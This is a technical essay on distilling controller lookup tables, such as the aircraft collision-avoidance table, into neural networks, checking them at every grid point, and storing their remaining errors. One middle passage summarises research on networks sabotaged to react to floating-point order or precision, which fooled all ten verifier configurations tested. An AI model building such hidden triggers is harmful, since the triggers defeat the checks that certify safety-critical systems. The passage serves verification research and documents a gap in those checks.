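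Enumeration can prove a property like the one in the table exactly, but that property is different from action equality, which both networks fail. Jia and Rinard never aimed for action equality. For a project that does, the same 0.866-second run is a failing test that also lists every point still to be repaired.

The large network takes about 247 kB at four bytes per number, almost as much as a packed table that stores one of five actions at each of the 860,672 points, which takes about 250 kB and has no errors. A table of scores would take about 17 MB at four bytes per score, so the network saves a lot of memory only if the system needs approximate scores.

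The property that Jia and Rinard check concerns a nearby aircraft when the previous advisory was "weak right". They first describe the required output as "strong left", but when they explain the check, they look for "weak right". This inconsistency shows why the check should be written as code before anyone argues about its result. Jia and Rinard report how long the check took, but not whether the network passed.

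It is also easy to check too few points. The property covers angles to the other aircraft between −0.4 and −0.14 radians. The grid angles are about 0.157 apart, and two of them, −0.314 and −0.157, are in this range. Combined with the listed values of the other variables, they give the 60 points that Jia and Rinard count. But a measured angle of −0.395 is also in the range, and it rounds to −0.471, which is outside it. By their own definition of the set to check, the grid points at −0.471 belong in it, which makes at least 90 points. The extra runs add no noticeable time, and a check without them does not prove the property for every measurement in the range.

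### How far enumeration reaches

Jia and Rinard's large network processed about a million points per second on one core, without special optimization for speed. The next table shows what that speed allows.

| Inputs to check | Points | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft grid above | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
| All 35 grids of the aircraft controller | 30 million | 30 seconds |
| A grid of 120 million points | 120 million | 2 minutes |
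| Five inputs of 7 bits each | 34 billion | 9.5 hours |
| Five inputs of 8 bits each | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Five inputs of 16 bits each | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 billion years |

The table has a second row because the full controller has two more inputs, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (7 values) and the previous advisory (5 values). It uses a separate network for each of the 35 combinations of these values. Jia and Rinard trained networks for one combination.

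Each point can be checked independently, so the work splits easily across cores, machines or a graphics processor (GPU). The large network needs 61,000 multiplications per point, or about 61 billion per second at the speed above. A GPU that sustained 10 trillion per second would finish the five 8-bit inputs in just under two hours, but would need more than 200 million years for the five 16-bit inputs. Coarser rounding helps far more than faster hardware, because each extra bit on all five inputs multiplies the work by 32, and faster hardware allows only a few more bits in total.

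Leaving out input combinations that cannot occur also reduces the number of points to check. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together instead of one by one. For example, if two sensors measure the same quantity, each with 256 possible values, and never differ by more than two steps, only 1,274 of their 65,536 combinations can occur. The aircraft grid also has a few redundant points, because it lists both −π and π for each angle and these are the same direction. If the rounding layer always returns −π for that direction, 819,200 points remain.

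The rounding layer has to enforce any such exclusion. If the two sensors disagree by ten steps because one has failed, the layer must return one of the 1,274 checked pairs or hand over to a backup controller. Otherwise the network runs on an input that the check skipped.

Other researchers have taken up the approach. Bak's project *CAREER*, which began in 2023, handles networks with few inputs by rounding the inputs and running them through the network in batches, instead of using a network verifier. It combines these runs with an analysis of how the controlled system moves.

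### The check must run the deployed arithmetic

A check on a workstation covers only the program on that workstation. The program on the controller's chip may give different answers even with the same weights, because computers round floating-point numbers after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations and the precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 evaluated from left to right is 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1. Similarly, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

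Each neuron in the large aircraft network sums up to 100 products. A compiler may reorder the additions to save time, or merge a multiplication and an addition into a single step that rounds once instead of twice. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, then adds the partial sums. The software library, the memory size and the number of inputs in a batch can also affect the order of the additions.

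These differences are usually tiny, but a grid has many points and a single error fails the check. If moving to another chip changes the gap between the two best scores by at most one millionth, and the gaps are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then about one of the 860,672 points would have a gap small enough for the action to flip. Across all 35 aircraft grids, there would be about 30 such points. A network that passed the full check on a workstation could well fail it on the chip.

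Szász and colleagues show how large the effect can become when someone exploits it. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer is doing its arithmetic and make the network give wrong answers under the condition they were built to detect. On a GPU with PyTorch, one of these networks classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. On a CPU with another library, Flux, the pattern was reversed.

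Jia and Rinard ran their grid points in batches because this is much faster, but a controller in an aircraft or a car receives one state at a time. Even with the same weights on the same machine, the additions can happen in a different order, which can change the output. The final check should therefore send the points through the controller the same way the running system does.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on their manipulated networks. All ten missed the network that reacts to precision and the one with the best-hidden reaction to the order of additions. Six also missed a network with an easier trigger. The verifiers correctly bound what the network would compute with exact real numbers, but the deployed program computes something else. The best-hidden trigger never fired in the eight environments the team tried, so it exposes a gap in the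 proofs rather than an observed failure. The team also sabotaged these networks deliberately, so their failures don't measure how often a normally trained network changes its answer between platforms.

Earlier attacks used other methods. Jia and Rinard published one in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), alongside their enumeration method. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. A 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits rounding errors inside the verifier's optimisation software, and it misled three of the verifiers in the comparison. Rounding can also cause false alarms. Jia and Rinard cite a report that the verifier Reluplex occasionally produced spurious counterexamples. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses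 the same gap for proofs that small input changes leave a network's answer unchanged.

Enumeration avoids this problem if it runs on the target, because it uses the target's own arithmetic instead of a model of it. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. If the order of additions varies between runs, as it can on a GPU, running each point once does not prove the program correct. Determinism is easier to get with integer arithmetic, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as no intermediate result overflows. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied decimal point, as a possible way to make proofs hold for deployed networks.

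Small chips are often fast enough to check every input. A microcontroller that manages 10 million multiplications per second would run the large aircraft network about 164 times per second, so the 860,672 points of one grid would take about an hour and a half. All 35 grids would take a little over two days, or a few hours on a dozen identical boards. If this is still too slow, Jia and Rinard allow an accurate simulation of the target chip, which must then match the chip's results bit for bit.

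A third option is to record the smallest gap between the best and second-best scores during the workstation run. If engineers can prove that the chip changes every score by less than half that gap, the chip will choose the same actions and no second run is needed. But the proof has to cover the actual compiler output, and a single near-tie among millions of points makes the gap too small for such a proof, so running the points on the chip is usually less work.

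Whichever way the team chooses, the result applies only to one compiled program on one type of chip. A new compiler version or a different maths library requires a new run, even if the weights are unchanged.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation authorities have started to write down what a company must show when it moves a trained network onto aircraft hardware. The most detailed public text is Issue 02 of the Concept Paper on machine learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. The paper is guidance and not yet law. It distinguishes the "trained model", which comes out of training, from the "inference model", which runs on the aircraft.

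Several of EASA's objectives concern the step from the trained model to the inference model. The company must list the properties the network must keep, then verify that conversion and optimisation have not harmed them. EASA expects this verification to require specific methods such as formal proof. The company must also identify the differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, including differences in maths libraries, and assess their effects. EASA waives this second objective if the company verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. A full enumeration on the chip fits that exception well if enumeration can settle the listed properties.

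EASA's guidance leaves the choice of properties to the company and allows tolerances, so it does not itself require action equality. A company that wants action equality has to include it in its list of properties. Enumeration covers every combination of all the operating parameters, which goes well beyond the tests EASA asks for, which cover all pairs of parameters. But EASA also wants evidence that the network's output stays stable under sensor noise, and tests of the complete subsystem with its real sensors, and enumeration provides neither. For GPUs, EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for features such as non-deterministic processing and that new guidance is necessary.

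The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are also writing an industry standard together, named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their slide deck *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. According to the slides, the approach is based on performance thresholds and accepted error rates. A project that tolerates no wrong grid point would therefore set itself a stricter threshold than the standard requires.

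According to the slides, reviewers can also trace each piece of code in conventional aviation software to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a network. Enumeration partly closes this gap when the network compresses a verified table, because each table entry acts as a requirement for one input and the check compares the network with every entry. Reviewers still have to trust the table, the rounding layer and the checking program, but they can review these with ordinary methods.

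The publication date of the standard, ED-324, has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. As of October 2026, the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion reports with use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

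EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The consultation on the first proposal ran until March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for specific domains. EASA (2026) also put a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper out for comment until 12 August, with new material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

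The August 2025 draft of the first edition of ED-324 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. A network trained on a finished table meets both conditions, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered until a second edition. The draft also excludes functions above development assurance level C (level A is the most demanding). On large passenger aircraft, any function whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A, so the first edition would not cover a network in that role, even if it had passed the check at every grid point.

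## Training a small network on the whole table

Once the check exists, engineers can train a network by distillation and run the check on each attempt. Overfitting does no harm here, so they can train on every grid point and need not hold back test data.

This also makes it easier to choose the network's size. In ordinary machine learning, an oversized network may do worse on new data, but here it only uses more memory and computing time. In one of their car examples, Majumdar and colleagues found that the error always fell as they made the network deeper.

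### The aircraft table

Julian and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table has seven state variables and 120 million grid points. It stores a score for each of five advisories at every point, for a total of 600 million numbers and over 2 GB. The original table from dynamic programming took hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning the grid where the scores vary smoothly had already shrunk it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a controller that would fit on existing ones, which meant less than about 120 MB.

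A packed table of advisories would have met that target without any errors. Three choices among five advisories fit in a byte (5^3 = 125), so 120 million points take 40 MB. But the system also needs the scores, for three reasons:

- The controller averages the scores of several possible states when its sensors are uncertain.
- Up to 30 other aircraft may be nearby. The controller computes scores for each of them and then either adds the scores up or uses those of the most dangerous aircraft.
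- Designers tune the system by subtracting "online costs" from some scores during flight. For example, after a strong turn they lower the scores of "clear of conflict" and of weak turns, so that the alert does not end too early.

Any replacement for the table must therefore approximate the scores closely too, and simpler methods could not do so in the available space. Linear regression had a root mean squared error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it did hardly better than predicting the average score everywhere. Decision trees of up to 100 MB had an error above 3.0 and chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points.

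The team's first network had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's memory. Training took four days on four graphics processors. The network's error was 0.923. This is a very good approximation for so little memory, but the network's advisory still differed from the table's at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million points.

### The asymmetric loss

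Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. The usual loss for scores is the squared error, which doesn't measure whether the network ranks the actions in the right order. Suppose the table gives two actions scores of 1.0 and 0.9. A network that outputs 0.94 and 0.96 picks the wrong action with a squared error of 0.0072, while one that outputs 1.2 and 0.7 picks the right action with a squared error of 0.08, about eleven times larger.

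Julian and colleagues multiply the squared error by a factor when the error is harmful, meaning that the network scores the best action too low or any other action too high. In the example, a factor of 20 raises the wrong network's loss to 0.144 and leaves the right network's at 0.08. For the aircraft, the factor for the best advisory is four times that for each of the others, because there are four others.

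The network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turning advisories when trained with plain squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. The 6–10% it still missed is well above the overall error of 2.02%, so the overall figure probably understates the error in states where the aircraft has to turn.

The new loss also tolerates errors that widen the gap between the best action and the others, which can prevent the online costs from changing the network's choice when they would change the table's. In the example, subtracting 0.15 from the better action's score in the table lowers it from 1 to 0.85, below the other action's 0.9, so the table's choice changes. The same subtraction lowers the network's score from 1.2 to 1.05, which is still above 0.7, so the network's choice stays the same. The team fixed this by applying the online costs to the table first and using the resulting best action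 in the loss.

The team made another improvement by removing a penalty from the training data and computing it with a short formula during flight. The table subtracts this penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" if the last advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their current courses. The penalty makes the score jump by 15 or more between neighbouring regions, and a small network reproduces such jumps poorly. The same method works for any part of a table that a formula reproduces exactly, and it leaves less for the network to learn.

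### Splitting the table among 45 networks

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was too slow for hundreds of evaluations per second on old hardware. The team therefore split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a network of about 11,000 parameters on each part. Only one network runs for each state, so the system was 3% faster than the table, and total memory stayed about the same.

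The team then simulated 10 million encounters with each version.

| Controller | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks | 185 | 4.75% |
| Same, with the penalty computed separately | 156 | 4.35% |
| Same, with online costs in the training | 145 | 3.14% |

The final networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table. The difference is about 21 in 10 million encounters, which could be chance. But a network that is wrong at some grid points could plausibly still match its table in simulation. Between grid points, the table uses the nearest point while the network interpolates smoothly, and the team credits this interpolation for some of the avoided collisions.

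Majumdar and colleagues point out that distillation doesn't guarantee that the aircraft networks choose the same action as the table. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that good simulation results don't guarantee this either. Bak and Tran later found collisions in the closed-loop behaviour of networks from an early prototype of this system (discussed in a later section).

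### Measuring the distance to zero errors

A project that tolerates no wrong grid points needs a better progress measure than average loss. The margin at a grid point s is the score of the best allowed action minus the score of the best forbidden one:

m(s) = max f_a(s) over allowed actions a − max f_b(s) over forbidden actions b.

If the project requires action equality, only the table's action is allowed. The network is correct at s if the margin m(s) is positive. Points where every action is allowed need no check. The network is correct on the whole grid exactly when its smallest margin is positive, so training can stop once that happens.

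In the hand-written braking network, "brake" scores 0 and "coast" scores d + ½ − v(v+1)/2. The smallest margin between the two scores is ½, which occurs at the points on either side of the boundary between braking and coasting, such as d = 9 and d = 10 at v = 4.

Average loss is a poor substitute for checking every point. A common loss for choosing actions is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and then takes −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct action. If another action has the highest score, p is at most ½ and the loss at that point is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. On the aircraft grid of 860,672 points from the previous section, an average loss of 0.001 therefore allows up to 1,241 wrong points. The average would have to fall below about 0.0000008 to rule out errors on its own. A network can reach zero errors long before its average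 loss is that low, so computing the margins directly is easier. The full check takes less than a second on that grid, so engineers can run it after every pass through the training data.

Training beyond the first positive margin is worthwhile because it leaves room for the score changes that a different chip or further compression will cause. However, margins have no fixed scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 also multiplies the smallest margin by 1,000, but the network is no safer because the errors from rounding the weights grow too. Engineers should therefore compare margins with the score errors they expect on the same network.

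### A loss that accepts any allowed action

If the project only needs allowed-action correctness, training should accept any allowed action as a correct output. Majumdar and colleagues give an example where the allowed control inputs for getting around an obstacle are −3, −2, 2 and 3. A network that outputs one number and minimises its squared error against all four would output their average, 0, which is forbidden. Their network instead outputs a separate score for each control input, and the training labels mark all four as valid. The network can then learn to use the same action in neighbouring states that allow it, which is easier for a smooth function to represent.

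A natural loss, −ln of the total probability of all allowed actions, can be low even when the controller picks a forbidden action. This can happen when several actions are allowed. Suppose two allowed actions have probabilities of 0.3 each and a forbidden one has 0.4. The allowed actions total 0.6, so the loss is only 0.51, but the controller picks the forbidden action because it has the highest probability.

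A loss based on the margin avoids this problem:

loss(s) = max(0, γ − m(s)),

where γ is the margin that the engineers want. It is zero exactly when the best allowed action leads every forbidden one by at least γ. In the example, m(s) is ln 0.3 − ln 0.4, or about −0.29, so the loss is positive and training continues. The drawback is that this loss raises the score of only one allowed action, the one that happens to lead. Early in training, that leader may be an action that the neighbouring states cannot use. A reasonable approach is to start with the total-probability loss, which leaves the choice open for longer, and switch to the margin loss once few errors remain.

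### Getting rid of the last errors

Most grid points are far from any boundary between actions, and the network soon gets them right. After that, most points in a random sample do little to improve it. Jia and Rinard's larger network was wrong at about 12,600 of 860,672 points, so a random batch of 1,000 points would contain only about 15 errors.

Reweighting makes the network train more often on the points it gets wrong. After each full check, the training program collects the failing points and fills half of each batch with them. Each failing point then comes up about 35 times as often as before when there are 12,600 failures, and about 36,000 times as often when only 12 are left. The other half of the batch should include correct points with small margins, because a change that fixes one point can easily break its neighbours. Even with reweighting, the number of failures may level off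 above zero.

Splitting the grid can help at that stage. Each part gets its own network, and a simple rule selects which one to use, as with the 45 aircraft networks. When a network passes the check on its part, engineers can freeze it while they work on the others. They can also give more neurons to the parts that need them. But separate networks can't share weights, so splitting the grid into too many parts wastes memory.

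Engineers can also enlarge the network, but this saves memory only while the network stays smaller than the packed table of actions. Jia and Rinard's larger network already takes about as much memory as the table. Majumdar and colleagues trained networks for six systems and did not reach zero errors on any of them. Depending on the system, the network chose a forbidden action in about 0.002% to 3.6% of winning states. They store the correct actions for these states separately, as the next section describes.

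### What theory says about the smallest network

The number of parameters a ReLU network needs to memorise N points with arbitrary labels grows more slowly than N if no two points are too close together, a condition that grids satisfy. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020) showed that about N^(2/3) parameters suffice. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced this to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, and showed that no construction can do much better. For the grid of 860,672 points, √N is about 928.

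Their construction explains how this is possible:

1. The first layers map every point to a position on a line, with a gap of at least 2 between any two points.
2. The network divides the line into roughly √N blocks, each with roughly √N points. For each block, its weights store two very long whole numbers. One contains the positions of all the points in the block, written one after another in binary, and the other contains their labels.
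3. The remaining layers extract the positions one by one, compare each with the input and output the label that belongs to the match.

The resulting network is a lookup table stored in the digits of its weights. It has few weights, but each needs roughly √N bits. For the aircraft grid, the paper's formula gives about 50 bits for each point's position plus three for its label, so the stored numbers would take about 5.7 MB. The packed table takes 250 kB because it doesn't need to store positions.

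Vardi and colleagues prove, using the same counting argument that limits exact tables, that the weights must hold roughly N bits or more in total. With 32-bit weights, a format that can hold any choice among five actions at each of 860,672 points needs about 62,500 weights, however they are arranged.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct networks that can trade width W against depth L, with W²L² roughly proportional to N. They also cite a 2025 result of this form for evenly spaced inputs, as on a regular grid. Since such a network has about W²L weights, doubling its depth roughly halves the number of weights, but the total number of bits can't fall below the bound, so each weight may need twice as many bits. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies memorisation that also withstands small changes to the input,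 and its construction makes a similar trade-off, using roughly √N parameters with up to √N bits each.

The first aircraft network has only 0.16 bits per grid point, while an arbitrary table of five actions takes 2.3 bits per point to store. The network could not represent most tables of that size even approximately, so its 98% accuracy depends on the regularity of this table.

### What training finds in practice

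The theory shows that certain networks exist, but Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find them. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how large a sample a network could fit through training. They trained a network on a small sample, checked that it got every example right, and started again with larger samples until it failed. After a failure, they tried three more random starting points and confirmed that training had reached a minimum of the loss rather than stopping early.

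In most cases, the networks could perfectly fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. They fitted more examples with correct labels than with random ones, and ordinary data tables were easier to fit than images. Networks trained on small random batches fitted more data than those trained on the whole set at once, and ReLU did better than the older sigmoid functions. Small batches and ReLU are therefore useful defaults for anyone aiming at zero errors, as is trying several starting points.

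The capacity figures probably don't apply to controllers. The first aircraft network had 200 grid points per parameter and still got 98% of them right, so its table must be much more regular than a set of photographs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that requiring only 98% accuracy made little difference to their results. That may not hold for controllers, because the last errors are likely to be at the boundaries between actions, where neighbouring grid points fall on opposite sides.

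### Students that are easier to verify

Distillation can also turn a network (the teacher) into one that is easier to verify (the student), as *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) does for large networks. The student learns from both the correct label and "soft targets", the teacher's scores for all the options. Soft targets carry more information than the label because they show which options were nearly as good as the correct one. A table of scores from dynamic programming provides soft targets without a teacher network.

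A smoother student can be easier to verify. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. *Cocktail* (2021) first combines several controllers into a mixture that is too complex to verify easily, then distils it into a single network while keeping this constant low. The student had a much lower constant than would be expected from ordinary distillation, and in the experiments it used less energy than the mixture.

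Requiring the student to be correct at every grid point limits how smooth it can be. Suppose two neighbouring points a distance h apart need different actions, and each has a margin of at least m. The difference between the two actions' scores must change by at least 2m over that distance, so its slope is at least 2m/h. In the braking example, with m = ½ and h = 1, the slope along the distance axis must be at least 1, which is exactly the slope of the hand-written network. Shrinking all the scores reduces the slope and the margin in the same proportion, so it doesn't help. Penalising steep slopes too strongly will therefore cause errors at the boundaries between actions.

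The student can also be a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), building on the older method DAgger. The current tree controls the system in simulation, the teacher labels the states it visits with the correct action, and the program trains a new tree on all the labels collected so far. VIPER gives more weight to states where the teacher's best and worst actions have very different scores. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) mentions DAgger's success in reinforcement learning but uses an exact conversion like that of Chang and colleagues.

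Trees from VIPER are small enough to analyse, but they may differ from the teacher anywhere, especially in states that the simulation never visited. If a complete table exists, states need not be collected by simulation, and a tool like dtControl can build an exact tree from the table. VIPER's weighting makes sense when some errors are acceptable and the aim is to avoid the most harmful ones. If a single error counts as failure, it is better to give more weight to the states the student gets wrong.

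Proving that a student network stays close to its teacher across a continuous region still takes a lot of computation. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), a network with five layers of 128 neurons learns to imitate a larger one that predicts how a system moves. Checking that the two differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes. If the same bound applied to a controller's action scores, it would guarantee that the student chooses the teacher's action only in states where that action outscores the next best by at least 1.2.

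## Storing the network's remaining errors in an exception table

Training usually leaves a network wrong at some grid points. Engineers can store the correct actions for those points in an exception table, which the controller checks before it uses the network. The controller is then correct at every grid point however many errors the network makes, so the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the controller needs.

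In the braking example, a network with a single output could coast whenever d ≥ 4v. It needs only three numbers, because it can score "brake" as 0 and "coast" as d − 4v + ½. At every speed up to 7, 4v is at least v(v+1)/2, so the network never coasts where only braking is allowed. The exception table is therefore empty if the project requires only allowed-action correctness. The controller is also fairly useful. From d = 20 and v = 4, the car stops three units short of the wall, whereas it would stop 14 units short if it always braked.

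If the controller must always choose the same action as the target policy, "coast whenever allowed", the same network has 28 errors, such as d = 10 to 15 at v = 4, where it brakes too early. Because there are only two actions, the exception table can just list these points, and the controller does the opposite of the network's output there. Identifying one of 256 points takes eight bits, so the list takes 224 bits, almost as much as the 256-bit table of all actions.

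### The construction and its guarantee

Majumdar and colleagues build such a controller in four steps:

1. They train a network on all winning states and count every allowed control input as a correct answer.
2. They run the trained network at every winning state and collect the states where its highest-scoring input is forbidden.
3. For each failing state, they copy all allowed inputs from the original controller into the exception table.
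4. At run time, the controller looks for the current state in the exception table. If the state is there, the controller uses a stored input. Otherwise, it uses the network's highest-scoring input.

Storing all the allowed inputs of a failing state makes sense only if another program will choose among them. Otherwise one input per state is enough.

The paper states as a lemma that the compressed controller has the same winning set as the original. At every winning state, the compressed controller picks an input that the original allows, so any path the system can take under the compressed controller is also possible under the original. All paths of the original meet the specification, so the compressed controller succeeds from every winning state. It can't succeed from any other state of the finite model, provided that the original winning set contains every state from which some controller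 can succeed.

The argument holds only if the original table meets the specification whichever allowed inputs the controller picks. The table for the robot that can walk back and forth between rooms A and B forever fails this condition, and an exception table would not fix that.

The network must also choose the same control inputs at run time as it did during enumeration, so engineers should collect the failing states on the target chip. They can instead add every state where the two best scores are close enough for rounding to swap them, since an unnecessary exception only wastes a little memory. Any change to the weights can create new errors, so engineers should build the final table after all other compression steps.

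The same method works for action equality if step 2 collects every state where the network's action differs from the table's. It helps little with score equality because a trained network almost never reproduces a score exactly, so nearly every grid point would become an exception.

### A different correction for the system model

Majumdar and colleagues also compress the finite model from which they compute the controller. For every state and input, the model contains a box of possible next states. A network predicts the centre and radius of each box, and a single correction then makes all the predictions safe to use:

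corrected radius = predicted radius + largest centre error + largest radius error.

The program checks every state-input pair to find the largest error in the predicted centre and the largest error in the predicted radius. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.1. If the true box runs from 4 to 6, its centre is 5 and its radius is 1. If the network predicts a centre of 5.1 and a radius of 0.9, adding both errors to the predicted radius gives a corrected radius of 1.2. The corrected box runs from 3.9 to 6.3 and contains the true one.

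Adding extra next states to the model makes it more pessimistic but keeps it sound, because they can remove allowed inputs but never add a dangerous one. Enlarging the controller's set of allowed inputs, however, could add a forbidden one, so the controller needs individual exceptions.

The correction saves a lot of memory but can make the model much more conservative, because the worst error anywhere enlarges every box. Across the six systems in the paper, the corrected forward models contain an average of 59% more transitions than the originals. These extra transitions may cause the synthesis to find fewer allowed inputs and a smaller winning set.

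The team therefore tried a second method. The network predicts the corners of each box, and the program stores the correct next states wherever the predicted box misses any of them. This method adds only 3% more transitions on average, but its networks take up 13 to 33 MB, compared with 488 kB for the first method.

### What the reported sizes leave out

The next table gives results for all six controllers. TORA is a standard test system in which a rotating weight steadies an oscillating platform. The last column gives the estimated memory needed for the exceptions, assuming that the program stores all the allowed inputs of each failing state at four bytes per number, and that failing states allow as many inputs as other states do on average.

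| System | Allowed state-input pairs | Failing states | Original table, as reported | Compressed size, as reported | Exceptions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2 variables | 2.15 million | 0.00185% | 275 MB | 1.21 MB | 0.6 kB |
| Car, 3 variables | 2.87 million | 0.216% | 465 MB | 1.05 MB | 124 kB |
| Car, 4 variables | 93.5 million | 3.63% | 2.24 GB | 1.35 MB | 81 MB |
| Car, 5 variables | 1.69 billion | 0.451% | 47.1 GB | 1.48 MB | 213 MB |
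| Inverted pendulum | 816,000 | 0.108% | 78.3 MB | 0.89 MB | 11 kB |
| TORA | 47.8 million | 0.0378% | 7.65 GB | 0.89 MB | 361 kB |

Majumdar and colleagues report that compression reduces the controllers' memory by a factor of 7,130 on average and up to 31,800. However, the compressed sizes appear to leave out the exceptions. The paper describes these sizes as the memory taken by the network, and the pendulum and TORA both have a compressed size of 892 kB even though TORA must have more exceptions. The pendulum has at most 816,000 winning states, and its network fails on at most about 880 of them. TORA allows at most seven inputs per state, so it has at least 6.8 million winning states, and its network fails on at least 2,580 of them.

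The exceptions make little difference for the smaller systems but take up most of the memory for the two largest cars. With the estimated exceptions included, the reduction factor falls from 31,800 to about 220 for the five-variable car and from about 1,660 to 27 for the four-variable car. The exceptions would take less memory than estimated if failing states allow fewer inputs than average, which may well be the case. Storing only one input per failing state would reduce the memory further.

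The original tables may also be smaller than reported. For the cars with four and five variables, the reported size is close to four bytes for every number in every pair. For the other four systems, it is about eight times that, so these four figures may be in kilobits instead of kilobytes. If so, the pendulum's original table would take 9.8 MB instead of 78.3 MB.

The pendulum is small enough to compare with a packed table.

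| Pendulum controller | Size |
|---|---|
| All allowed pairs, as reported | 78,300 kB |
| All allowed pairs, at four bytes per number | 9,800 kB |
| Compressed controller, as reported | 892 kB |
| The network's 41,747 weights and biases, at four bytes each | 167 kB |
| Exceptions, at 23 bits each | at most 2.5 kB |
| Packed table with one input per winning state | 44 to 306 kB |

The paper doesn't explain why the reported size is five times larger than its layer widths imply. The authors may have measured saved model files, which can contain training data such as the optimiser's state. The reported size of the system model's networks supports this. It is 488 kB for every system, but the two networks for the five-variable car contain only about 5,000 numbers in total, or 20 kB.

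The packed table stores one of seven inputs per state in three bits. Its size is given as a range because the paper counts state-input pairs, and the 816,000 pairs could belong to anywhere from 117,000 to 816,000 states. The figures also assume that a formula numbers the winning states without gaps. The network and its exceptions take about 170 kB, which is smaller than the packed table only if the winning states have fewer than about 1.8 allowed inputs on average. The reported reduction for the pendulum is a factor of 88, but the reduction relative to the packed table is at most a factor of about 1.8, and the network may well take more memory than the table.

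### When a network with exceptions saves memory

Suppose a grid has N points, the network errs at E of them, it takes k bits to identify a point and a bits to store an action. The network saves memory compared with a packed table if

network bits + E × (k + a) < N × a.

Jia and Rinard's aircraft grid has 860,672 points, and the controller chooses among five actions. Each exception therefore takes 23 bits, 20 for the grid point and three for the action. The next table shows the rule applied to their two networks, which agree with the original lookup table at 96.87% and 98.54% of grid points.

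| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases, at 32 bits each | 43 kB | 247 kB |
| Exceptions | 77 kB | 36 kB |
| Total | 120 kB | 283 kB |
| Packed table, at three bits per action | 323 kB | 323 kB |

The less accurate network gives the smaller exact controller. Moving to the large network removes about 14,400 exceptions, which saves 41 kB, but adds about 51,000 weights and biases, which take up 204 kB. At these sizes, an extra 32-bit weight saves space only if it removes at least 1.4 errors on average. Engineers can also shrink the packed table to about 250 kB by packing the actions more tightly, and the large network then loses its size advantage over the table.

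The rule also limits how inaccurate a network can be and still save memory. Even if the network itself took no memory, the exceptions would take more memory than the packed table once the error rate exceeded a/(k + a), which is 3/23, or 13%, on this grid. For the small network, the limit is about 11%.

On very large grids, the exceptions limit how much memory the controller can save. With k-bit keys, a-bit actions and a fixed error rate p, the controller can be at most a/(p × (k + a)) times smaller than the packed table, however small the network is. For example, with 28-bit keys and 9-bit actions, the five-variable car's error rate of 0.451% would limit the saving to a factor of about 54. Reducing the number of errors therefore matters more as the grid grows.

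### The same method in databases

Some databases also combine a network with a table of its errors. *DeepMapping* (Zhou, Candan and Zou, 2023) trains a network to return a row's values from its key, such as an order's status from its order number. An auxiliary table stores the rows that the network gets wrong, and a list of bits marks which keys exist.

Their program chooses the network by training many candidates and comparing the total size of the network, the auxiliary table and the other parts. Accuracy matters only because it affects this total. The chosen networks correctly reproduced between 66% and 81% of rows on average, depending on the dataset. The auxiliary table took up most of the memory in most cases on a standard database benchmark. A similar search would favour the small aircraft network over the large one.

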